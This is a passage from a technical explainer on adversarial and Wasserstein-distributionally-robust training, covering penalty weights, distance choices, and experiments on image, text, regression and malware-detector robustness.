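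The distance used in the adversary's penalty determines which norm ‖w‖ the learner applies to its weights. If the penalty uses Euclidean distance, ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length. If the penalty depends only on the largest change to any one feature, ‖w‖ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the result is the square-root LASSO, a method that tends to set many weights to 0.

These formulas assume that the adversary cannot change labels. Blanchet and colleagues show that if it can, with the same penalty per squared unit, the label counts as one more feature with a weight of −1. In the Euclidean case, √(‖w‖² + 1) replaces ‖w‖, and the worst-case error in the example rises from 0.09 to 0.117. They find a similar result for logistic regression, but only if the budget limits the average distance instead of the average squared distance.

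### Training a neural network

A neural network has no such formula for its worst case. When Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, took up the problem, adversarial training usually meant following the gradient of the loss to change each image within a hard limit. Nobody could tell whether this procedure found the worst change. Sinha and colleagues replaced the limit with a price and kept γ fixed throughout training. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

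1. Draw a training record.
2. Starting from its original input, climb the loss minus γ times the squared distance by gradient ascent, with the model held fixed. Their experiments used 15 ascent steps.
3. Take one gradient descent step on the model's parameters, treating the changed input as ordinary data.

Here the learner doesn't need to calculate how the adversary's response changes with w, as it did in the games with targets. The learner minimises the same total that the adversary maximises. At the maximum, a tiny shift in x̂ leaves that total unchanged to first order, so the change in the adversary's response adds nothing to the learner's gradient. This result, Danskin's theorem, holds only if the ascent has reached the global maximum and that maximum is unique.

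Sinha and colleagues require γ > M because they assume only that the cost of moving has a curvature of at least 1. The squared distance has a curvature of 2, so γ > M/2 is enough. Under this condition, each ascent step reduces the remaining distance to the peak by a constant factor. The outer loop then approaches a point where the gradient is zero at the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent, with the average squared gradient falling in proportion to 1/√T over T steps. Stopping the ascent early adds an error that further training does not remove. The guarantee also weakens as γ approaches the threshold, because the penalised loss becomes less smooth in the model's parameters.

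Training took five to ten times as long as ordinary training, which was typical of adversarial methods at the time.

### The certificate

The duality also lets the learner compute a certificate after training. The sum of γρ and the average penalised worst case is an upper bound on the expected loss for every distribution within ρ of the training data, even for values of ρ not used in training.

The bound is tightest when ρ equals the average squared distance that the adversary moves at the chosen γ. In the regression example with γ = 3, this average is 0.01, so the certificate of 0.09 is exact at ρ = 0.01. At ρ = 0.04, the same γ gives a certificate of 0.18, while the true worst case is 0.16.

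Sinha and colleagues add a statistical error term so that their bound also covers the distribution the training data came from. The term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n records but grows with the network's complexity. They acknowledge that it may be too large for practical use where security is critical, and their plots omit it. A learner can avoid the term by computing the bound on test records, but the bound then covers only shifts of those records.

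Both forms depend on finding the true penalised worst case. If the ascent stops at a lower local maximum, the computed value is too small and may no longer be an upper bound. For the logistic record above, it would be 0.020 instead of 1.003.

### What the 2017 experiments found

The first experiment used points in a plane, labelled by whether they lay inside or outside a circle, so the correct boundary was round. Ordinary training and training against a one-step gradient attack both produced lopsided boundaries. Penalised training with γ = 2 produced a nearly symmetrical one, but only when each unit in the network applied a smooth activation function to its input.

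The second experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with γ = 0.37. For a fair comparison, Sinha and colleagues set the radius for the hard-limit methods so that its square equalled the average squared distance the penalised adversary moved the images. All methods classified at least 99% of unaltered test digits correctly. Under projected-gradient attacks, which take repeated steps to increase the loss while staying within a hard limit, penalised training had the lowest error, whether the limit applied to the Euclidean distance or to the largest change in any pixel.

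At that γ, the adversary's objective was concave for 98% of the training data. At half that value, about 0.18, concavity failed for more than 10% of the data, and the differences between the methods became less clear. Compared with methods trained specifically against an adversary with a limit on how much it can change each pixel, penalised training did better against imperceptible changes but worse against large ones.

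In the third experiment, a simulated agent moved a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 400 steps. During training, the adversary was penalised for altering the state that followed each action. Sinha and colleagues then changed the simulation's physics and ran each agent 1,000 times.

| Test environment | Ordinary agent, average steps | Robust agent, average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
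| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

The robust agent did much better in the harder environments and no worse in the original one. It also learned faster in the original environment, possibly because the altered states made it explore more. The robust agent was compared only with an agent trained without an adversary, so the experiment doesn't show whether penalising the adversary works better than other ways of making an agent robust.

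### Why the guarantee rarely covers deep networks

Many networks use the ReLU activation, which turns negative values into 0 and leaves positive values unchanged. The slope of the loss can then jump, so M is infinite and no γ satisfies the condition. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst change to an input is NP-hard for such networks. They recommend smooth alternatives such as the exponential linear unit.

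Smooth activations make M finite but not small. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* that even a simpler constant, the greatest rate at which a network's output can change, is NP-hard to compute. Known upper bounds on this rate are around a million for AlexNet, an early image classifier, and M is generally at least as hard to bound.

An enormous γ would make the objective concave, but the adversary would then hardly move. When the objective is concave, the length of a move is at most the slope of the loss at the original input divided by 2γ − M. If M and γ were both a million, the move would be at most a millionth of the slope, and adversarial training would be almost identical to ordinary training. Useful values of γ are far below the concavity threshold of M/2. The MNIST experiment came close to meeting the concavity condition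 because its network was small and the changes were slight.

### Learning from an unfinished attack

If the ascent stops before it reaches a peak, the learner's gradient should include how the attack changes with the model. *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game* (Zuo, Liang and colleagues, 2021) does this for language models with a method called SALT. SALT uses a hard limit instead of a distance penalty, and it is meant more to improve accuracy on ordinary text than to protect against attackers.

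Words are discrete, so SALT's adversary changes their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. It starts from a small random change and takes K gradient steps to make the model's predictions differ as much as possible from those on the original text. If a step makes the change too large, the adversary brings it back within the limit. The learner minimises its ordinary loss plus a multiple of the difference in predictions.

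The learner differentiates through these K steps, as in Naveiro and Ríos Insua's method. The learner's gradient has a direct part, which holds the adversary's change fixed, and an interaction part, which measures how that change would respond to new learner parameters. Computing the interaction part requires multiplying second-derivative matrices by vectors. Zuo and colleagues approximate these products with two extra backward passes through the network.

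If the ascent reached a unique maximum within the limit, the interaction part would normally be 0, for the same reason that Sinha and colleagues can ignore it. SALT differs from ordinary adversarial training because its ascent stops before it converges. It keeps K small so that the adversary does not become too strong, and one or two steps proved enough.

On English-to-Vietnamese translation, SALT raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 30.3 to 32.8, compared with 31.6 for the best earlier adversarial method. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the BERT-base model averaged 81.5 with ordinary fine-tuning, 83.8 with SMART and 84.5 with SALT. SMART is an earlier method that ignores the interaction, but it also differs from SALT in other ways. On questions written by people to fool language models, SALT scored 49.3% on the development set and SMART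 47.8%.

The same derivative could help a learner whose penalised adversary has too few steps to converge. It would not help with the logistic record above, because the ascent there converges to the wrong peak, where the interaction part is 0.

### Stronger adversaries at a low price

Recent work has focused on the case where γ is too low for concavity. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues observe that the adversary's problems for different records differ only in each record's starting point. Solving them separately can waste distance.

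In one example, two inputs lie in a plane and γ = 3. Gradient ascent moves the input at (−1, 1) to about (2.17, 1.98) and the input at (1, −1) to about (−3.96, −2.00). The squared distances add up to 36.6. If the two inputs swapped destinations, the sum would be 28.0, and the losses would stay the same because they depend only on the destinations. The adversary's penalty, which is γ times the sum, is therefore about 26 higher than it needs to be.

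A true worst case contains no such waste, whether between two records or within any larger group. The adversary's average total provably falls short of the maximum by at least γ times the wasted squared distance per record. If the loss is convex in the learner's parameters, the adversary's average shortfall during training also limits how close the learner is guaranteed to get to the best model.

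The first of two proposed remedies, multi-start particle ascent, pools the points that the adversary finds for a batch of records. Each record moves to the point in the pool that gives it the highest total, and the ascent continues from there. For any positive γ, the probability of coming within a given tolerance of the true worst case tends to 1 as the batch grows. However, an image with thousands of pixel values may need an impractically large batch, and the computation per round grows with the square of the batch size.

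The second remedy trains another neural network to map original inputs to changed ones. *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space* (2025) had already used such a network. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also require the map to be the gradient of a convex function. In one dimension, such a map never reverses the order of two inputs. In higher dimensions, swapping the inputs' destinations cannot reduce the total squared distance.

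The comparison also included a method from *Gradient Flow Sampler-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Xu and Zhu, 2025), which draws random samples from a worst-case distribution instead of looking for a single worst point. All methods trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attack was AutoAttack, a collection of attacks, with a hard limit of 0.5 on the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images.

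| Training method | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.12% | 0.20% | – |
| Hard limit on each image | 90.05% | 50.26% | 659 s |
| Penalty, separate ascent for each image | 90.08% | 48.86% | 1,320 s |
| Xu and Zhu's sampling | 91.03% | 50.37% | 6,396 s |
| Penalty, neural map without the restriction | 89.46% | 44.27% | 11,051 s |
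| Penalty, shared points | 91.39% | 54.47% | 3,612 s |
| Penalty, gradient of a convex function | 91.41% | 57.71% | 4,037 s |

Separate ascent, the approach of Sinha and colleagues, did slightly worse than a hard limit and took twice as long. The hard-limit model had an advantage because it was trained against the same kind of attack used in the test. Both remedies overcame this advantage, and the restricted map did almost nine percentage points better than separate ascent.

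Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues describe the restricted map as faster than every other Wasserstein-penalty method they compared it with, but in their own timings separate ascent took a third of the time. Wasted distance explains only part of the ranking. The two remedies had the least waste and the highest accuracy under attack, but Xu and Zhu's method wasted about seven times as much distance as separate ascent and was still more accurate.

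The results on other kinds of shift were mixed. On images with noise, blur or simulated weather, separate ascent averaged 79.2% accuracy, compared with 81.9% for ordinary training. Sharing points raised the average to 83.2%. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set that involves no adversary, ordinary training was the most accurate at 87.1%, while the restricted map scored 82.6%.

In a repeat of the cart-and-pole test, the adversary changed the pole's mass and length during training. The restricted map kept the pole up longest in every environment, including those with physical conditions outside the training range, and shared points came second.

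### Training for a chosen budget

These methods still require the learner to fix γ. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, object that a fixed γ may be right for some budget without being close to right for the budget the learner wants. They set the budget directly and approximate the worst case for small shifts:

worst expected loss ≈ ordinary loss + √ρ × (root-mean-square slope of the loss in the input)

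In the regression example, the slope at each record is 2|r|‖w‖, and its root mean square is 0.4. The approximation gives 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.08, compared with the exact 0.09. It also divides the budget correctly among the records here, because it moves each record in proportion to its slope, as the exact adversary does. Computing the slope requires no bound on M, but the approximation becomes less accurate as ρ grows.

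Bai and colleagues fine-tuned five image classifiers that other researchers had already made robust to hard-limit attacks. After at most 20 passes through the CIFAR-10 training images, accuracy under attacks with a budget shared across images rose for all five, by 1.15 to 9.66 percentage points. Under a hard limit on each image, accuracy rose for the two networks trained only on CIFAR-10 and fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points for the three trained with extra data. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by 1.0 to 3.6 points. The test attacks closely resembled the one used in training, so the gains might be smaller against a different type of attack.

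*Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) keeps the penalty but lets its coefficient γ vary with the model. It considers a worst-case shift together with the shift that a model causes when people react to its deployment. A variable γ fits the regression result above, where the best γ is always ‖w‖² plus a further amount. A fixed γ that is above the blow-up threshold for one model can fall below it for a model with larger weights. Setting γ by this formula keeps it above the threshold as long as the model has some error.

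## How to choose the distance, and when to use a hard limit

Nearly every adversary so far has faced a penalty on squared Euclidean distance, largely because it keeps the algebra simple. The choice of distance changes the predicted attack: it determines which features the adversary changes, and whether the adversary moves a record further when it has more to gain from doing so.

The earlier model gives feature A a weight of 2 and feature B a weight of 1, so the record (1, 1) scores 3. The adversary has a squared loss and wants a score of 0. Each restriction in the table is set so that the adversary lowers the record's score to exactly 1.5. The last two columns show what the same adversary does to records that score 1 and 6.

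| Restriction on the adversary | (1, 1) becomes | Score 3 becomes | Score 1 becomes | Score 6 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, γ = 5 | (0.40, 0.70) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Plain distance, 6.71 per unit | (0.40, 0.70) | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Absolute distance, 6 per unit | (0.25, 1.00) | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Weighted squared distance, 8 for A and 2 for B | (0.63, 0.25) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Hard limit of 0.67 | (0.40, 0.70) | 1.5 | 0 | 4.5 |

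### Squared distance

At γ = 5, the penalty is 0.05 for a change of 0.1 in one feature, 5 for a change of 1 and 500 for a change of 10. Because the penalty for a small enough change is close to zero, the adversary moves every record it can gain from moving at least slightly, however large γ is. Real attackers often have a fixed cost of getting started, which a squared distance leaves out.

A squared distance also gives a smaller penalty when the adversary spreads a change over many features. Changing one feature by 1 adds a penalty of γ, but changing ten features by 0.1 each adds only γ/10. If a model has k features with a weight of 1 each, the smallest penalty for lowering the score by 1 is γ/k, so the model looks easier to attack as k grows. That is plausible for pixels, but rewording ten sentences slightly may be more work for a spammer than deleting one.

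*Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* lists a property that papers on strategic classification usually assume: a detour through an intermediate point never incurs a smaller total penalty than the direct move. Squared distance lacks this property, since two steps of 0.5 incur half the total penalty of one step of 1. This causes no problem if the penalty is measured from the original record. But if each round measured the penalty from the latest version, an adversary could move any distance with almost no total penalty by taking tiny steps.

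The case for squared distance is mainly mathematical. With a convex loss, it guarantees a single best response, and with a squared loss, it gives the formula that the fast solvers depend on.

### Plain and absolute distance

If the adversary's loss is the score itself, a plain Euclidean distance penalty makes the adversary either stay put or move without limit. In the example, the switch happens at a penalty of √5, or about 2.24, per unit of distance. A squared loss removes this problem. With a penalty of 6.71 per unit, the adversary moves each record until its score is 1.5 and ignores records that are already closer to the target. This suits people who don't bother with small gains.

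When the adversary cares only about a yes-or-no decision, squaring the distance makes no real difference. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* covers any penalty that never falls as distance grows, including the logarithm of 1 plus the distance. The learner needs to know only the greatest distance a person would move. If approval is worth 4, a linear penalty of 2 per unit of distance gives the same maximum distance, 2, as a squared penalty with γ = 1.

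An absolute distance penalizes the adversary for the sum of the changes to the individual features. If one unit of change lowers the score by 2 in feature A and by 1 in feature B, and the penalty per unit is the same for both, the adversary changes only A. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) proves the general rule for yes-or-no decisions that people change only the features with the highest ratio of weight to penalty per unit.

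If two features share the highest ratio, the best response is no longer unique. For example, if A costs 6 per unit and B costs 3, lowering the score by 1.5 costs 4.5 through A, B or any mixture of the two. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (2024) handles such ties by adding an assumption about the direction in which people move.

Absolute distance suits attackers who make a few targeted edits. For word features that can only be 0 or 1, it equals squared distance unless the model allows fractional changes.

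The norm of w in the learner's own penalty should depend on the distance used, as it does with a worst-case adversary. *One-Shot Strategic Classification* shows that the right norm is the most that one unit of movement can change the score. In the example, that is 2.24 under Euclidean distance, 2 under absolute distance, and 3 when distance is the largest change to any one feature.

### A separate price for each feature

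A weighted squared distance multiplies each feature's squared change by its own penalty coefficient. With coefficients of 8 for A and 2 for B, the adversary lowers A by 0.375 and B by 0.75, although A has twice the weight in the model. An infinite coefficient represents a feature that the adversary can't change. If A's coefficient is infinite and B's is still 2, the adversary lowers B to 0, and the score falls only to 2.

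When each feature has its own penalty coefficient, we can rescale the features so that the adversary's penalty becomes an ordinary squared distance with γ = 1. We multiply each feature by the square root of its coefficient and divide its weight in the model by the same number, which leaves the scores unchanged. The earlier formulas and least-squares solvers then apply, provided that all the coefficients are finite.

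Some features are easier to change together, such as a house's reported floor area and its number of rooms. *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation* (2020) accounts for this with a cost matrix that has an entry for every pair of features. The same idea works for squared distances. Suppose the penalty for changing A by a and B by b is 5a² + 5b² − 6ab, which is smaller when both move in the same direction. The adversary then moves the record to (0.26, 0.38) and lowers its score to 0.91, compared with 1.5 without the −6ab term. It changes B almost as much as A.

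Costs can also depend on the direction of the change. The quadratic cost in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities* applies only to increases in a feature, whereas an ordinary squared distance penalizes increases and decreases equally. All these refinements are difficult to use because someone has to estimate many coefficients. A model with 100 features needs 100 of them, or 5,050 if it includes joint costs for pairs of features.

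### A price or a hard limit

A hard limit lets the adversary move each record up to a fixed distance without penalty, and no further. For one record and one model, every penalty weight has a matching limit. If the adversary moves a record by 0.67 under some penalty weight, the same move is optimal under a limit of 0.67, because any point within that distance that gave the adversary a lower loss would also have been better under the penalty. Brückner and Scheffer accordingly treat the penalty and the limit as equivalent in their worst-case game.

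A fixed limit is no longer equivalent to the penalty when there are several records or the model can change, because how far the adversary moves under the penalty depends on the record and the model. At γ = 5, the matching limit is 0.22 for the record in the table that scores 1, 0.67 for the one that scores 3 and 1.34 for the one that scores 6. If the learner doubles its weights, the limit for the record (1, 1) rises from 0.67 to 1.07.

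The learner's best model and its error can therefore differ too. In the two-record example with γ = 1, the best model is w = 0.626, with an error of 0.152, and the adversary moves the inputs from 1 and 2 to 2.07 and 2.79. A hard limit of 0.94 on the distance each record can move would allow the same average squared distance. With that limit in place of the penalty, the best model barely changes, to w = 0.631, but its error falls to 0.071.

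Under the penalty, the record at 1 moves further because it starts further from the adversary's target, so the two records end up 0.72 apart. Under the hard limit, both records move as far as allowed and stay 1 apart, so the learner can still distinguish them easily. If the learner can add a constant to its predictions, it can undo the shift completely under the limit and reduce its error to 0, but under the penalty a constant reduces the error to 0.125 at best.

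Giving each record its own limit doesn't restore the equivalence. With limits of 1.07 and 0.79, the distances the records moved under the penalty, the learner's best model is w = 0.635. This is the Nash equilibrium of the game with simultaneous moves, because the learner's choice of w no longer affects how far the records move.

A hard limit suits cases with a real boundary, such as the point at which an inspector would notice a false claim. It also keeps a worst-case adversary's gain finite for any linear model, which a small penalty does not. A penalty is more realistic when effort can vary and people with more to gain make more effort. It is also easier to optimise, because under a hard limit the adversary's response can have kinks where a record reaches its target before it reaches the limit. A limit on the average squared distance behaves more like a penalty, since the adversary can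 make larger changes to the records where it gains most.

### Regression with a limit on similarity

*Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025) uses a hard limit in a game about predicting numbers. In its example, a surveyor values houses with a linear model. A house 1 km from a station is worth £500,000, while an identical house 4 km away is worth much less, so its owner has a reason to understate the distance. Claiming the house is next to the station would raise the valuation most, but the surveyor would spot the lie.

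The training data consist of fixed records and m records that the adversary controls. The adversary changes its records to bring the learner's predictions for them close to chosen targets. The learner minimises its average squared error on the fixed records plus its average squared error on the changed records, measured against their true labels.

The limit requires the cosine of the angle between the original and changed records (their cosine similarity) to be at least δ. In the two-feature example, (0.40, 0.70) has a similarity of 0.96 to the original (1, 1), so it is allowed at δ = 0.95. The record (0.25, 1.00) has a similarity of 0.86, so it is not allowed.

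But (0.01, 0.01) has a similarity of exactly 1, although its score is only 0.03. The angle between two vectors doesn't depend on their lengths, so the limit restricts only the proportions of the features. The adversary can multiply every feature by the same positive number without using up any of the limit. The paper's prediction formula has no constant term, so this multiplies the prediction by the same number. An adversary can therefore turn any positive prediction into any positive target, whatever δ is. A best response that does this hits the target just as it does when changes carry no penalty.

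The choice of cosine similarity comes from a companion paper on text, in which Benfield and colleagues use the language model BERT to represent emails as lists of numbers. They take a spam message warning that an account has been compromised and reword it to say that the account is in danger. The reworded message evades a simple classifier and has a similarity of 0.992 to the original. A string of random letters evades the classifier even better but has a similarity of only 0.735. An unrestricted adversary would choose the random letters, but requiring a similarity of at least 0.9 rules them out.

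Both papers look for a model by solving a system of equations that a locally best model should satisfy under certain technical conditions. This approach does not require the adversary's problem to be convex, so it works with any smooth measure of similarity, but the solution may not be the best model overall. In the regression game, the permitted region is a convex cone whenever δ is positive, so this generality isn't needed to handle a non-convex region at the thresholds near 1 that the authors favour. The companion paper's proof that the region can be non-convex relies on a negative δ.

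### When several responses are equally good

The adversary in the regression game can also have several best responses. Like Brückner and Scheffer, Benfield and colleagues then assume it picks the one that is worst for the learner, which is called the pessimistic rule. The optimistic rule assumes it picks the one that is best for the learner. This gives an easier problem to solve, but Benfield and colleagues reject it because an opponent has no reason to cooperate.

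The choice between the optimistic and pessimistic rules matters when the adversary is indifferent between outcomes that affect the learner differently. Suppose the record (1, 1) has a true label of 3, the adversary only wants its score to be 2 or less, and the hard limit is 0.67 in Euclidean distance. The adversary can lower the score as far as 1.5 and is equally satisfied with any score from 1.5 to 2. The learner's squared error is 1 under the optimistic rule and 2.25 under the pessimistic one. Adding even a tiny penalty on distance breaks the tie, because the adversary then stops at 2.

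In the regression game, the two rules give the same result for any given model. A record may have many best responses, but they all lead to the same prediction, and the learner's error depends only on that prediction. The pessimistic rule would matter with a different loss or a nonlinear model.

### The regression experiments

Benfield and colleagues tested the method on 4,898 wines with 11 features and 414 houses with six. They trained on 80% of each dataset and let simulated adversaries change a tenth of the remaining records. Each adversary had its own similarity threshold between 0.8 and 1 and aimed for a value two standard deviations above the true label. They compared the method with ordinary linear regression and a regression version of Brückner and Scheffer's game.

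The new method had the lowest error on both datasets when δ = 0.95 and the adversary controlled very few records (one for wine and two for houses). As the number of controlled records, m, increased, the error generally rose and levelled off near that of ordinary regression, although the housing model also did well with 13 to 23 records. The authors conclude that an adversary with too much influence makes the learner overly pessimistic.

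The best value of m is hard to interpret because the learner averages its error separately over the changed and the fixed records. When m = 1, the single changed record counts as much as all the fixed records together. The test is also weaker than it looks, because the simulated adversaries optimised their changes against one initial set of weights rather than against each model being tested. A model could therefore do well partly because it differed from those weights.

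The paper also measures how far the adversary moved each feature. For wine, residual sugar moved most and chlorides hardly moved. For houses, the distance to the nearest station moved most, while the transaction date and longitude moved least. The paper treats features that moved little as the most vulnerable, because a small change was enough to fool the model. But an adversary also barely changes a feature when the model gives it little weight. Telling these cases apart would require dividing each feature's effect on the prediction by the size of its change.

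The companion paper compares the methods on emails and product reviews. Brückner and Scheffer's Euclidean penalty did worse than the similarity limit in most years of email and struggled to beat ordinary logistic regression on reviews. The paper suggests that Euclidean distance may not suit BERT's representation. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model with no limit on the adversary also generally did better than the Euclidean penalty. The similarity limit made the results much more consistent between starting points. The loosest of its three thresholds, 0.9, gave the worst median performance.

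### Changes that real attackers can make

These restrictions all apply to lists of numbers, but a spammer has to edit a message and a malware author has to edit a program, and the result must still work. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) points out that distance can overstate or understate how much a change hinders the attacker. Adding many instructions that do nothing is a large change that barely hinders the attacker, while removing one JavaScript tag is a small change that may disable the malware. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) observes that padding a program can alter almost any feature that a detector reads without running the program.

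Many features also depend on one another. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) gives the example of debt-to-income ratios in credit scoring. An adversary that changes the ratio but not the debt or income describes an applicant who cannot exist. Turning a list of features back into a program is a problem, just as it is for an email. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) adds that a valid edit to a program can change other features as a side effect. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) therefore defines attacks by the edits available to the attacker. The edited program must keep its function, look plausible and survive preprocessing.

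Tong and colleagues tested how much this matters for detectors of malicious PDF files. They trained each detector against an adversary that minimised the detector's score plus a squared-distance penalty with γ = 0.005. Then they attacked it with EvadeML, a tool that inserts, deletes and swaps parts of real PDFs and runs each version to check that it is still malicious. The table shows the share of 100 malicious files that EvadeML failed to disguise.

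| Detector | Ordinary training | Squared-distance penalty | Penalty with some features frozen | Training on EvadeML's own attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (file structure) | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost (file structure) | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate (file content) | 2% | 100% | – | 96% |

The penalty alone helped a lot, but it left the two structure-based detectors well short of what training on real attacks achieved. Most of that gap closed when the adversary could no longer change a few "conserved" features, which malware needs in order to work. Only eight of SL2013's 6,087 features and seven of Hidost's 961 were conserved. Freezing them is equivalent to giving each an infinite weight in a weighted squared distance, so the fix stays within the same family of models.

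In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) asked the same question in three fields. Their low-compute attacks misspelled words or changed features with little regard for whether the result was possible. Their realistic attacks replaced words with synonyms, kept network traffic valid or modified working Windows malware. The table shows accuracy under a realistic attack after each kind of training.

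| Task | Ordinary training | Training on cheap attacks | Training on realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris dataset) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

These attacks, which take little compute, used hard limits or spelling changes instead of a distance penalty, but the same objection applies. Generating more of them did not help. For malware, even a low-compute attack that respected known rules about the features gave no protection, so ruling out impossible values is not always enough.

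Defenders of distance penalties can reply that a penalty only has to predict how the data will shift, not produce working malware. The botnet result supports them. None of the examples generated with little compute satisfied the known constraints on network traffic, yet training on them gave complete protection. These unrealistic attacks and the realistic ones changed the traffic in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.97, and both relied most on the same feature, the bytes sent from one port. For malware, the similarity was 0.39, and the realistic attack moved the files much further.

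Similar directions do not guarantee full protection, however. In the text tasks, the similarity was about 0.9, but training on misspellings gave only partial protection against the synonym attack. That attack made more varied changes, many of them in regions the misspellings never reached.

Detectors trained with a simple model of the attacker's penalty can also generalise better than those trained on a single real attack. Tong and colleagues tested their PDF detectors against MalGAN, an attack that adds features from harmless files. Most detectors trained on EvadeML's attacks caught none of the disguised files, while those trained with the squared-distance penalty and frozen features caught all of them.

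Changing the features may help more than changing the distance. When Tong and colleagues reduced each of PDFRate's 135 features to whether it was zero or not, the detector resisted every EvadeML attack without adversarial training. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* argues more generally that designers should choose features with attackers in mind before training a model.

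## How to set the penalty weight, and what a wrong weight costs

After choosing the features and the distance, the learner has to set the penalty weight γ. The right value depends on the adversary, so the learner usually has to guess or measure it. In the two-record example, a guess within a factor of two does fairly little harm, but a guess ten times too low can leave the learner worse off than if it had ignored the adversary.

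### An exchange rate between loss and distance

Moving a record by one unit adds a penalty of γ to the adversary's prediction loss. At γ = 4, a one-unit move is worthwhile only if it lowers the prediction loss by at least 4. The value of γ therefore depends on the units of both the predictions and the features.

Suppose a model predicts house prices in thousands of pounds from the distance to a station in kilometres. Switching from kilometres to metres multiplies every squared distance by a million, so γ has to fall by the same factor to describe the same adversary. Switching from thousands of pounds to pounds multiplies the squared losses by a million, so γ has to rise by that factor.

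Suppose we record the inputs of the two-record example in tenths, as 10 and 20 instead of 1 and 2. The naive model's weight becomes 0.1, and its predictions on unchanged data are still right. But if the penalty weight γ stays at 1, the penalty for the same move is a hundred times as large, so the model's error after the adversary responds appears to be 0.0005 instead of 1.25. Setting γ to 0.01 restores the error of 1.25.

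Many analysts divide each feature by its standard deviation before training. A shift of one standard deviation in any feature then incurs a penalty of γ, unless the analyst weights the features separately.

The ratio α = ‖w‖²/γ has no units, so it is easier to compare across datasets than γ. The adversary closes a fraction α/(1 + α) of the gap between the honest prediction and its target. For the naive model in the two-record example, it closes 9% of the gap at γ = 10, 50% at γ = 1 and 91% at γ = 0.1. Wang and colleagues used γ = 0.1 in their 2022 speed tests for both a wine dataset with 11 features and an apartment-building dataset with 107. This is reasonable for timing a solver, but the same γ may describe a strong adversary on one dataset and a weak one on the other.

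### Very large and very small weights

In the least-squares game, α shrinks to 0 for any fixed w as γ grows, so the prediction after the adversary's response approaches w·x and the learner's problem approaches ordinary least squares.

Lowering γ limits how much the input can affect the prediction. The input contributes w·x/(1 + α), which is at most √γ‖x‖/2 for any w, because the input has little effect when w is small and the adversary can override it when w is large. At γ = 0.1, the two predictions in the example can differ by at most 0.16, although the true labels differ by 1.

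In the limit, the input's contribution vanishes, and the prediction is α/(1 + α) times the target. The learner can still set this fraction anywhere between 0 and 1 by shrinking w in proportion to √γ. The best fraction is z·y/‖z‖², where z and y are the vectors of targets and labels for all the records. If this value falls outside the range, the best fraction is the nearer end of the range. In the example, the best fraction is 9/18, or one half, so both predictions approach 1.5 and the total squared error approaches 0.5, the same as for the best constant prediction.

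This solution depends on knowing γ almost exactly, because the learner is in effect relying on the adversary to supply the constant that its own model lacks. At γ = 0.0001, a weight of 0.01 makes the adversary move both predictions to about 1.5, for an error of 0.495. If γ is really ten times higher, the adversary moves them only to about 0.3, and the error is 3.4. If γ is ten times lower, the predictions are about 2.7 and the error is 3.5.

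### The cost of a wrong weight

The table shows the total squared error of four models in the two-record example. Three are each the learner's best model for a particular γ, and each column gives the errors for one true value of γ.

| Model | w | Error if γ = 10 | Error if γ = 1 | Error if γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 | 0.041 | 1.25 | 4.13 |
| Trained for γ = 10 | 0.93 | 0.011 | 0.93 | 3.96 |
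| Trained for γ = 1 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.152 | 2.71 |
| Trained for γ = 0.1 | 0.27 | 2.58 | 1.96 | 0.356 |

When γ is set correctly, game training cuts the naive model's error by a factor of about 4 at γ = 10, 8 at γ = 1 and 12 at γ = 0.1. If the true γ is 0.1, the model trained for γ = 1 has an error of 2.71, which is nearly eight times the best possible error but still lower than the naive model's 4.13. If the true γ is 10, the same model has an error of 0.55, about 13 times the naive model's, because training shrank its weight to counter a large shift in the inputs that does not occur.

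In this example, overestimating γ is therefore safer than underestimating it if the baseline is the naive model. A learner that sets γ too high always does better than that baseline, though worse than the best model, while one that sets γ too low can do much worse than the baseline. Compared with the best model, however, overestimating adds more error. Training for γ = 1 adds 2.36 to the error when the true γ is 0.1 (an overestimate), but only 0.54 when the true γ is 10 (an underestimate).

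Smaller mistakes in γ do much less harm. If the true γ is 1, training for γ = 2 gives an error of 0.30 and training for γ = 0.5 gives 0.35. Both are about twice the minimum of 0.152 but far below the naive model's 1.25.

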